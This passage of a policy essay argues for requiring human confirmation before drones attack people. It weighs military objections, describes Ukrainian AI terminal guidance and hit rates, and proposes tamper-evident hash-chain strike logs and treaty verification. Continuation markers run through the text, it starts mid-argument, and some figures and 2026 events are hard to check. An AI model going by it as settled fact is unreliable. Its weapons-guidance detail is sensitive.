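The third question would also spare soldiers who are asleep or hiding motionless, although the law usually allows an attack on them. An army that is unwilling to accept this could keep the drone watching for two minutes or fly it closer. A sleeping man may wake at the noise and reach for his rifle, but an unconscious man will not.

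## Objections from military effectiveness

The sequence for attacking the rifleman requires 50 seconds, two operators and a working link to the drone. An officer could fairly object that he may have none of these in battle. Critics of human approval make five main arguments: operators are too slow, jamming cuts them off, there are too many drones for them to supervise, the enemy will not wait, and machines make fewer mistakes than people. Some of these arguments are very strong when the target is a missile but much weaker when it is a person.

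### Speed

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some attacks reach the defender within seconds.
2. An operator needs longer than that to judge a target and approve a strike.
3. A defender who has to wait for approval will therefore lose people he could have saved.

The objection that human confirmation is too slow is plainly right for defence against missiles. The American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, entered service in 1980. Sari (2026) notes that it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. The British Parliament's research office, POST, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences. But the ICRC's proposals and the Pentagon's directive both allow these weapons, and a confirmation rule for strikes on people would not affect them.

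People move much more slowly. The distances and speeds in the table are illustrative.

| Attacker | Distance when detected | Speed | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | 2 km | 300 m/s | 7 s |
| Soldier on a motorcycle | 500 m | 50 km/h | 36 s |
| Person walking across a border strip | 100 m | 1.4 m/s | 71 s |
| Soldier running with his kit | 300 m | 3 m/s | 100 s |
| Soldier running from a nearby house | 30 m | 3 m/s | 10 s |

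The speed argument therefore applies to infantry who appear at very close range, such as out of fog or a tunnel, and it can also apply to a mass attack. Suppose 100 soldiers charge a position from 300 metres away and would reach it in 100 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to see that a man is charging with a rifle, judging every soldier individually in that time would take ten operators. One operator could just manage it if the soldiers advanced in ten squads and he approved strikes on whole squads he was watching. This gives individuals less protection, though few people surrender while charging.

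These times make the rule look slightly better than it is, because an attacker can shoot from 300 metres without reaching the trench. But defenders can still fire rifles and machine guns under a confirmation rule, since the person aiming the weapon has chosen the target. The rule is the greatest disadvantage at an outpost with no people in it, where a delay may mean losing equipment and ground.

Speed is a poor reason to let a border gun fire without human confirmation, because a guard usually has plenty of time to look at someone approaching on foot. POST reports that Israel uses fixed, uncrewed guns on its border and that South Korea has tested them. These guns can fire automatically at people who approach.

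Speed also matters to attackers. A soldier who crosses a gap between two buildings may be visible for only five seconds, and under a confirmation rule he will often get away. This is a real drawback, but the army can save time elsewhere without approving strikes faster. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that the head of US Air Force special operations told Congress that AI "bots" had converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds during the Iran war, so that troops could share it with drone operators.

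Speed can also be a reason for caution. At a hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Communications

The communications argument is the most serious of the five for small drones:

1. An enemy can jam the link between an operator and a drone.
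2. A drone that needs approval cannot strike anyone if the link fails first.
3. The enemy can therefore defeat a confirmation rule with a jammer.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is the best-known study of the problem. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for it. She describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses the link to its operator during the final approach. Larger ones with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas.

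Drones also lose their links for reasons other than enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, especially when a drone descends towards its target. Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces. Better coordination could prevent some of this interference without new autonomy.

#### How terminal guidance works

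Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after the link fails. With a typical Ukrainian system, the strike proceeds like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on live video.
2. He places the target in the centre of an enlarged picture and flips a switch. The software draws a red square around the target and takes control.
3. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.
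4. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it fails, the drone carries on.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a drone module that costs about $50 to $100 and consists of a camera and a small computer. It guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and works against people as well as equipment, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Le Monde report.

AI guidance for drones has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The technology came into large-scale use on small drones that year, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art, a defence newsletter.

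#### What it does to hit rates

Bondar's interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for one target could often manage with one or two. This roughly fits the success rates, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

Skilled pilots gain less because they already succeed 30–50% of the time. Raising that to 70–80% would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7.

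Newer figures are similar but come from people with a commercial interest. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports that two Ukrainian companies claim their guided drone is two to four times more effective. RBC-Ukraine reports that all of the first ten test launches with The Fourth Law's module hit their targets. This does not establish a hit rate above 75%, because a drone with a true rate of 75% would hit all ten targets in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

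Defence Matters points out that no outsider has verified the headline figures for this module, and that nobody has published how often it locks on to the wrong thing. A "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. That may be good enough against a trench, but it is weak evidence that the drone struck the person the pilot chose.

Breaking Defense called the planned expansion "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems too high. If half the drones hit 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average is 45%, three times the old rate of 15%. A twelvefold increase would also require four times as many drones.

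#### What confirmation would cost

A confirmation rule would allow nearly all of this improvement. In the Ukrainian military, "last-mile navigation" means guidance that takes over once the target is in the drone's view and the operator has confirmed it. The reported gain therefore comes from how well the software flies the drone and does not require it to select whom to attack.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones and 20 lose their links before the operators have found anyone. The other 80 would make 12 hits without guidance, a rate of 15%, and 60 hits with guidance, a rate of 75%. If the army also let the 20 disconnected drones choose their own targets, and half of them hit someone, it would gain ten more hits, some of them on the wrong people. A confirmation rule would prevent only those ten hits. The number of disconnected drones and their success rate are invented for this example.

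The operator loses the chance to abort when the link fails, but approving the strike late limits the risk. If the operator approves it just outside a portable jammer's range, about 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 80 km/h hits about 14 seconds later. The delay between approval and impact is about the same for a Hellfire missile. Some software can recognise targets from 2 km in good conditions, but if the operator approved the strike at that distance, the judgment would be 90 seconds old at impact.

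#### Following a target and choosing one

Outlook India notes that resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone autonomous. A useful test is what the drone does if the person the operator chose is no longer there. A drone that picks its own targets will attack someone else who matches its target profile, while one that follows a chosen target should miss or turn away.

A drone should also break off its attack when it loses the chosen person for more than a moment, because if it locked on again without the operator, it would be choosing the target itself. ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, has a reported precision of about 90 cm, which may be too coarse to distinguish two men walking side by side.

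Accounts disagree about whether drones in Ukraine already choose their own targets. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* cites Bondar as saying that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. But the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes Ukraine's Saker Scout as an autonomous drone that can find and strike infantry and 47 types of military equipment. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as autonomous. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call the Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July "fully autonomous", although its operators had reportedly directed it there.

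#### Keeping the operator connected

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jammers cannot interrupt them. The pilot can therefore watch the person and turn the drone away until just before impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's use fibre-optic control. It does not explain how it got these figures, so they are weak evidence, but fibre-optic control is clearly no longer rare.

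The cable's spool uses carrying capacity that could otherwise go to explosives or a larger battery. The cable's length limits the drone's range, and trees, wreckage and sharp turns can snag or break the cable. A cabled drone therefore suits an attack on a known trench better than a long search through a wood. The cable also doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs.

Other methods are meant to restore the radio link. A second drone can fly higher and relay the signal over a hill. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot can then take over on the other side and look for a target. None of these methods works everywhere, so a confirmation rule would sometimes prevent a strike, but much less often than the premises imply.

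### Mass

Supporters of autonomy also argue that future battles will involve more drones than operators can supervise, and that an army whose drones must wait for human confirmation will waste most of them. Ukraine has particular reason to worry about this because Russia has far more soldiers. Bondar found wide agreement among Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that machines should replace people in direct combat.

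The number of approvals is large but manageable. According to POST, Ukraine's digital ministry said that Delta, the army's battlefield information system, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, or about 83 an hour. At two minutes per judgment and 50% load, the earlier staffing formula would require 12 operators on duty. Many of the strikes must have been on equipment, which would reduce that number. The busiest hours would need more operators, but a large army could find them.

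Automation can also help with the shortage of pilots without taking over the decision to attack. If a pilot spends ten minutes flying to each target and 30 seconds judging whether to attack it, software that does the flying lets him judge far more targets. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. Learning to recognise a wounded man will take longer, but the army can use some of the training time it saves to teach that.

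An army can keep its soldiers away from the front and still have them decide whether to engage a person. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely.

The mass argument is strongest when an army uses a swarm against hundreds of small enemy drones approaching at once, but a confirmation rule would not apply there because the targets are objects. For a swarm sent to kill hundreds of people, it seems reasonable to limit the attack to the number of people operators can judge, since an army could otherwise escape the rule by buying more drones.

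### The adversary

Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, gave a short version of the fourth argument in late May 2026. He told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that armies must be able to remove him when required, "because our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". The premises are roughly:

1. Some enemies will let their weapons attack people without approval.
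2. An army that waits for approval will be at a serious disadvantage against them.
3. It should therefore be free to stop waiting.

Some enemies may well ignore the rule. A senior British military official said in a December lecture that machines were "already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". China's position is less clear. Its defence ministry said in March, according to Outlook India, that humans must keep control of weapons that use AI, but that does not show how its army would fight.

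The disadvantage is harder to establish, because it depends on the arguments about speed, communications and mass. If requiring confirmation barely reduces an army's effectiveness against human targets, that holds however the enemy behaves. To defend itself against the enemy's autonomous weapons, an army needs weapons that shoot down drones, not ones that kill people, and a confirmation rule for people lets anti-drone weapons fire by themselves. For example, The Fourth Law wants to put sentry drones in front of trenches, where they would launch automatically and ram incoming drones.

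Soldiers must obey existing law even if the enemy breaks it. For example, they may not shoot prisoners even if the enemy has shot theirs. But a government can reasonably ask what others will do before it accepts further limits in a new treaty. It could still require human confirmation as its own policy, see how much military effectiveness it loses, and change the policy if the loss is too great.

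Carns wants to keep the option of removing the human, but if every drone has an automatic setting for attacking people, a commander will be most tempted to use it when he is losing and operators are tired. Those are also bad times to rely on a hurried judgment that no one on the battlefield deserves protection. An army that keeps such a setting should at least say who may turn it on.

#### The British and NATO debate

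British policy never clearly required human approval, although the Financial Times headline suggests that Britain was considering whether to drop such a requirement. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which need not mean that a person approves each target. Carns said that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He insisted that his views fitted current policy, and he was probably right.

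Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that chooses a person to attack could therefore fall outside this definition if the government considered the earlier human involvement appropriate. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey said that no British commitment explicitly forbids removing humans from targeting decisions, but that removing them could put "significant pressure" on legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

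Some officials want to make human involvement optional. In February the British government began reviewing its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying they needed updating for the current threat. Its new Defence Investment Plan gives these systems more than $6.6 billion by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson. Britain has also become the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data.

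Since Carns spoke, Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting has become the third defence secretary of the summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The government's stated policy has stayed much the same. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must involve humans, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He also said that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing a UN instrument.

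Other NATO members are debating whether to relax similar limits, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Neither Semafor nor the Financial Times names these countries or reports a decision by the alliance, so it is hard to tell how far the debate has gone.

#### Caution from a special operations commander

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May that troops must be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations. According to AP, he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

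Bradley's concern was reliability, which matters to any commander whose own troops are nearby. He did not ask for human approval of every strike. An unnamed Pentagon official, asked about his remarks, said the department wanted tools that help troops find targets and strike them more quickly. Software that recommends a target and leaves the operator to decide can meet both aims.

#### Ukraine's plans

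Ukraine has one of the armies with the most to gain from autonomy, and it wants to automate much more of its fighting. Its officers told Bondar that they hoped to use autonomy in every part of an attack where it improved results, while limiting human input to the decision to engage. This plan would be compatible with a confirmation rule because a human would still make that decision.

Some of its suppliers want to automate more. ZIR's maker is working on drones that can fly into a set zone, then find and attack targets without communications. The Fourth Law plans to automate its drones in five stages: terminal guidance, bombing, target recognition, navigation without GPS, and take-off and landing. Pilots would eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. UNITED24 Media reports that the company also expects the technology to lead to autonomous interceptors and drone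 "nests".

Only some of these steps would affect confirmation. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself can still wait for an operator's approval before it bombs someone. That approval is lost when the company combines automatic target recognition with automatic bombing, because the last human decision is then to mark the map.

### Accuracy

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could behave better than soldiers. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. If software would behave better, requiring a human to approve its attacks could lead to more deaths.

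David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, now holds a similar view. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely distinguish civilians from fighters. According to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, a Bulgarian summary of his Guardian interview, he now thinks machines could attack lawful targets, including people, in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning. Humans would supervise the system and could adjust its moral rules, but would not approve each attack.

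*The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026) argues that the right comparison is between real systems in real conditions, because both soldiers and software work with incomplete information. Software may well be better than a tired pilot at recognising a tank by its shape, but that advantage does not automatically extend to recognising surrender. The ZIR and Saker Scout drones can both label something "infantry", but that label also fits a wounded soldier. Neither drone's published list of categories mentions people who have surrendered or are helpless.

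Arkin's argument about fear also applies mainly to soldiers in danger, not to remote operators. Operators may still be exhausted or angry, and the attacks around Kherson show that people can act inhumanely from a distance. But the case for replacing remote operators has to be based on how they behave, and a survey of troops on patrol in Iraq is only indirect evidence of that.

Software can also repeat one mistake on a large scale. If 1,000 drones carry a model that doesn't recognise kneeling with hands behind the head as surrender, every drone will make the same error until engineers find it. Human operators make more varied mistakes, and because some will recognise the gesture, their commanders have a better chance of noticing the problem.

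Armies could test Arkin's claim by comparing how software and operators respond to the same staged surrenders and injuries. Governments' records of their own mistakes are little help, since Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If the software did better, the sensible first step would be to let it block strikes that an operator has approved, as suggested earlier. Accuracy would become a reason to remove operators only if an army showed that they often veto attacks that should go ahead, or that no operator can be available.

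### What an army gains from confirmation

Confirmation can also have military benefits, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence on hit rates. The benefits all depend on operators who check each target properly and are free to refuse an attack.

#### Fewer attacks on its own side

Software that recognises infantry may not distinguish friendly soldiers from enemy ones. Both armies in Ukraine wear camouflage, hide from drones and send small groups into ground that neither fully controls. If one in 20 soldiers in a search area is a friendly scout, a drone that attacks any soldier it finds will hit a scout about once in 20 strikes. An operator who knows where the scouts are can prevent some of these deaths.

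Human confirmation will not prevent all friendly fire. In 2003, Patriot crews approved the shots that killed friendly airmen, partly because they trusted the computer's label for the aircraft. Confirmation reduces friendly fire only if the operator has information the software lacks and time to use it.

#### More surrenders

A soldier who thinks he has a 40% chance of surviving if he fights on has reason to surrender only if surrender offers better odds. If drones killed two of every three people who raised their hands, he would be more likely to survive by fighting on.

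Being able to surrender to a drone matters more as machines replace infantry. Bondar quotes a captured Russian who said that until he surrendered, he Lsaw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, "only drones". If a soldier in that position cannot surrender to a drone, he may have no chance to surrender at all, and the attackers will have to kill him or wait for him to leave.

Armies have long tried to make surrender attractive. During the 1991 Gulf War the US-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets, many of which told Iraqi soldiers how to surrender. Tens of thousands did, although weeks of bombing and hunger gave them other reasons. Ukraine's surrender hotline serves the same purpose.

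Each surrender can also save weapons. An army that needs to kill ten soldiers in a trench one by one will use about 13 guided drones at a 75% hit rate, or 67 unguided ones at 15%. If three of them surrender, the army saves about four guided drones or 20 unguided ones, though someone must then escort the prisoners.

A soldier looking up at a drone cannot tell whether a human has to approve the attack, so he has to rely on what he has heard about the army that sent it. Having humans confirm most strikes will therefore do little to encourage surrender if the army also sends out some drones that kill people with their hands up.

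#### Information from prisoners

The chance of getting useful information gives a commander a selfish reason to tell operators to spare anyone who might be surrendering. A prisoner may reveal where his unit is, when it plans to attack and how short of food it is, though he may also lie or know very little, and interrogators must treat him humanely. Searchers can take papers and a phone from a dead soldier, but they cannot question him. Ukraine and Russia also exchange prisoners, so a captured enemy may help bring home one of the army's own soldiers.

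#### Support from allies

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that the Western alliance has drawn strength for eighty years from moral legitimacy, shared values and the credibility these bring. Legitimacy matters more immediately to an army that depends on foreign weapons, money or intelligence, because its partners may find it harder to keep helping if its drones kill people who have surrendered and nobody can explain who made the decision.

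A mistake can also directly harm an ally. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member that supports Ukraine. Kyiv blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reports that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. A rule requiring confirmation before attacks on individual people would not have covered this strike on a facility, but an operator with a working link might have noticed that the facility was in Latvia.

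## Records that can show a human approved a strike

Allies, courts or a country's own parliament may ask its army to prove that a human approved a strike. The army would have to establish three things:

1. Somebody approved a strike.
2. The approval came before the strike and concerned the person whom the weapon hit.
3. The approval was a judgment and not a reflex.

A good log can prove the first two, provided that its entries were accurate when the system recorded them. It can only give evidence of the third, and it is more reliable for identifying a bad approval than for confirming a good one. Suppose a log shows that an operator watched a man for 25 seconds, answered every question on the screen and pressed "Strike". The log would be the same whether the operator was looking for signs of injury or thinking about something else. If he pressed the button after one second, however, he almost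 certainly made no judgment.

### What the log should hold

| What the army stores | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The video as it appeared on the operator's screen | Whether he could see the person's status |
| The software's recommendation, its confidence and the time it appeared | Whether he saw the label before giving his own answer |
| His first answer, his reason and his final decision | Whether he changed his mind to match the software |
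| The identities of the operator and the commander | Who must answer for the strike |
| The times of display, decision, release and impact | The order of events, how long he looked and how old the approval was |
| The state of the link throughout | Whether he could still abort |
| Refusals, expired requests and aborts | How often operators say no |
| The software version | Which other strikes may contain the same mistake |

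The army should save the picture shown on the operator's screen as well as the camera's original. If the operator saw only static, the clean original alone would make him look careless. The log must also include unbroken video of the target from the approval to the impact, to prove that the person who died was the one the operator approved striking.

Refusals matter as much as approvals, because without them nobody can calculate an approval rate or find out how often people surrender before impact.

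The best-known proposal for recording human approval of a strike comes from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who want to ban autonomous weapons. Their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposes filming the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander would each be responsible for a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon would not work without both keys. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it would still be difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. Somebody could borrow a key, though the film would make this riskier.

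Video of each request takes up little storage. At 5 megabits per second, 50 seconds of video takes up about 31 megabytes. A unit handling 60 requests an hour around the clock would produce about 45 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary memory card. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

### Weapons that do not come back

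An attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, so the operator has to keep the record. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station store and seal them.

Investigators can compare a returning drone's record with the operator's, but a drone that explodes leaves only the operator's record, so someone could falsify the whole account by tampering with one console. The operator's record also stops when the link fails. If jamming cuts the link 14 seconds before impact, the army can prove whom the operator chose but not whom the drone hit, unless another drone filmed the strike. The log should show those 14 seconds as a gap. Altmann accepts that the rules for drones that explode on impact still need work.

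### How to make tampering visible

An army that keeps its own records could alter them after a scandal. A hash function helps expose such changes. It turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

A tamper-evident log would work like this:

1. The console writes an entry for each event and stamps it with the time.
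2. It calculates a hash from the new entry and the previous entry's hash together. Each hash therefore depends on everything that came before it.
3. It signs the entry with a secret key stored inside the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it.
4. Every few minutes it sends the latest hash, or "digest", to another body, which notes when it arrived.

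#### Three entries

Suppose an operator refuses a strike on a man, but the drone kills him anyway. This example uses a toy hash function to keep the arithmetic short. Each entry becomes a four-digit number, in which the first digit gives the event (1 for display, 2 for refusal, 3 for approval, 4 for impact) and the other three give the time in seconds. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry and dividing by 997. The chain starts from a hash of zero.

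| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The console shows the man at 0 s | 1000 | 7 × 0 + 1000 = 1000 | 3 |
| The operator refuses at 20 s | 2020 | 7 × 3 + 2020 = 2041 | 47 |
| The drone hits the man at 45 s | 4045 | 7 × 47 + 4045 = 4374 | 386 |

The console sends 386 to the other body. A month later, somebody changes the refusal into an approval, so 2020 becomes 3020 and the second hash becomes 50 instead of 47. If they recalculate the rest of the chain to hide this, the final hash becomes 407, which does not match the 386 the other body holds. Deleting the refusal does not work either, because the final hash is then 78.

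A forger can easily defeat the toy function. If the forger also changes the recorded impact time from 45 seconds to 24, the final hash returns to 386, and the log shows an approval followed four seconds later by a strike. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false record that has the same hash as the real one.

The signature stops outsiders from adding entries. But the army may control the signing key, so the digest held elsewhere is the main protection against tampering by the army.

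#### Proving which came first

A digest that arrives at noon proves that the entries existed by noon, but not that the approval came before a strike at 11:59. The console's timestamp doesn't prove that either, because somebody could have set its clock wrong.

The weapon can help show that the approval came before the release. It could stay unarmed until it receives the approval's hash, then include that hash in the message it sends on release. Nobody can guess the hash in advance, so the approval must have existed before the release message. To prevent the army from reusing an old approval, the weapon could first send a random number that the new approval must contain. All this depends on the weapon's software working as the army claims.

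#### What the chain cannot detect

A hash chain protects whatever the system recorded, whether or not it is true. If an operator reports seeing a rifle that was never there, the chain preserves the false report. The Apache crew's log from July 2004, which left out the man's apparent surrender, would have passed every check described above.

The army can also rewrite any entries made since the last digest, so if it sends one a day, it has up to a day to change them. A strike from an unregistered console leaves no entry. Investigators need other evidence to catch these cases, such as wreckage, witnesses, or recordings from a second drone.

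### How reflexive approval shows up

A habit of approving strikes without checking them can show up across a few hundred log entries, but not in a single one. The simplest sign is an approval rate near 100%. This proves little on its own, since an operator should approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. It becomes suspicious when the army estimates that the software is wrong much more often than the operator rejects its targets.

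The careful operator in the earlier example, who rejected 70 of 100 wrong nominations and 45 of 900 lawful ones, approved 88.5% of requests overall. His chance of approving 50 in a row is about one in 450 (0.885⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0022). An operator who does so probably isn't checking. But among 500 careful operators, about one would have approved his latest 50 requests by chance, so somebody should watch an operator's recordings before accusing him.

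Decision times are another sign of whether an operator checked the target. If he needs 20 seconds of video to see whether a man is moving and approves after three, he has not checked. If the screen locks the button for 20 seconds and he nearly always presses it at 20.2, he was probably waiting for the lock to open. Taking as long to decide on a man firing a machine gun as on a blurred shape on the ground also suggests that he isn't checking. Records of this kind could largely settle the dispute over Lavender.

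Inserted test cases give the most direct evidence, because the army knows the right answer to each one. An operator who correctly rejects 70% of tests has about a one in 400 chance of wrongly approving five in a row (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). At three tests an hour, such a run could appear in under two hours at the screen.

If the operator answers before he sees the software's label, the log also shows how often he then changes his answer to match the label. On test cases, the army can count how many of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

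Operators will adapt to some of these measures. If a commander punishes quick decisions, operators may look away for 20 seconds and then press the button. No army appears to have published its operators' approval rates or decision times, so outsiders cannot tell how common reflexive approval is.

### Checking a treaty with sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann designed their proposal to answer the objection that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The same drone can attack under human control or by itself, depending on its software. Armies would not let foreign inspectors read that software, and could upload a different version the day after an inspection. Gubrud (2014) adds in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-documented software can be very hard to interpret.

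They would check after an attack whether a human had controlled it. In outline:

1. The state records what the operator saw and did, and keeps this record itself.
2. A "glass box" on the console, whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack.
3. The console sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command must have the earlier time.
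4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link.
5. Months later, it asks for the original records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It recalculates the hashes and compares them.

Altmann suggests that it would be suspicious if a weapon reacted faster than a human could, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have operators to control.

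If 5% of recorded strikes lacked a proper approval, a random check of 60 would find at least one such strike about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a state that cheats would try to keep those strikes out of the records. The 2013 proposal seals the record of each attack separately. Linking the records in a chain would let inspectors see if somebody had removed one.

#### Where the scheme is weakest

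Gubrud and Altmann want every remotely operated weapon registered and its glass box inspected periodically. That may be feasible for large drones that return to base, but Ukraine builds millions of drones, most of them small and expendable. Inspectors would do better to focus on the consoles, which are fewer and last longer.

They also have to trust the glass boxes. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes authenticating monitoring equipment as an open problem in arms control. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors mainly checked that neutron detectors responded to a test source, and did little or no testing for tampering in the detectors' software. A glass box that handles video, keys and hashes would be harder to check than a neutron detector.

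The proposal covers attacks on objects as well as people, with exceptions for close-in defences against missiles and shells. A treaty that required confirmation only for strikes on people would still need records of strikes on both. Otherwise an army could kill a man beside a mortar, name the mortar as the target, and leave inspectors no record to examine.

Gubrud thinks the scheme would be a sufficient deterrent where someone suspects that an autonomous weapon has been used. Altmann is more cautious in a later article and calls for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of how states might cheat. He also quotes an American commission on AI, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it. Doubts about verification matter politically because the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote,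 and verification was a major issue when it rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

There is no treaty to verify yet, and Human Rights Watch noted that the UN experts' text no longer mentions traceability. Altmann suggests that states could begin voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and, when asked, confirms that a recording is authentic.

### What armies must already investigate

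Existing law gives armies a reason to keep such records. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their forces and prosecute suspects where appropriate. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches by their subordinates. It also makes it a grave breach to wilfully attack someone knowing that he is hors de combat, if the attack kills or seriously injures him. A recording of the operator's screen is among the best evidence of what the operator knew.

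None of these rules expressly requires an army to record each approval. An army that keeps no such records can investigate a strike in good faith and still find no evidence of whether a human approved it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be "traceable". According to the Department of Defense, this means that relevant staff appropriately understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, including through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The requirement mostly concerns the software's history, so an army could know exactly which pictures trained a model without knowing who approved a particular strike.

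The directive also calls for protection against tampering and for standards on collecting data once a weapon is in service. Officials are to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, which leaves a record of how the weapon was classified. The directive does not expressly require a record of each strike approval.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, so that others can trace its AI-driven components. Similar records could be kept for strikes, and the record-keeping rules in the Senate's draft defence bill would partly require this.

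### Objections to keeping the records

#### Secrecy

Strike recordings can reveal how good an army's cameras are, how its crews work and where they were. To protect this information, Gubrud and Altmann propose that the state keep the originals and hand over only hashes until the information has lost its military value. Altmann expects this to take months, probably not much longer than a year.

They also claim that a leak of the hashes would reveal nothing useful. This is slightly too optimistic, because each hash carries a time stamp, so a leaked database would show how many attacks took place and when. An army can avoid this by sending one digest every ten minutes, whether or not it has attacked anyone. It can also hash the video, the times and the operator's answers separately, so that it can later show inspectors one part without revealing the rest.

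#### Capture by the enemy

An enemy might capture a drone or overrun a control station a few kilometres behind the front. The drone does not need to store the full record, and the console can encrypt its files with a public key so that only a private key kept in the rear can decrypt them.

Shelling may still destroy a console before it has sent its files anywhere. A state could exploit this by claiming that the enemy destroyed every inconvenient recording. Inspectors can check such claims by comparing loss rates. If a unit has lost 2% of its records overall but 40% of the ones they request, it needs to explain the difference.

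#### Operators who fear hindsight

An operator who knows that lawyers may later study his video frame by frame might refuse too often or switch off the recorder. Some extra refusals are acceptable, because the rule already tells him to refuse when in doubt. The greater danger is that investigators could blame him for missing a detail that is obvious only in hindsight, like the small figure in the Kabul footage.

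Reviewers should first watch the video at the size, speed and quality the operator saw, without knowing how the strike ended. The log may also protect the operator by showing that others share the blame, for example if his commander gave him ten seconds per target and the software reported 99% confidence.

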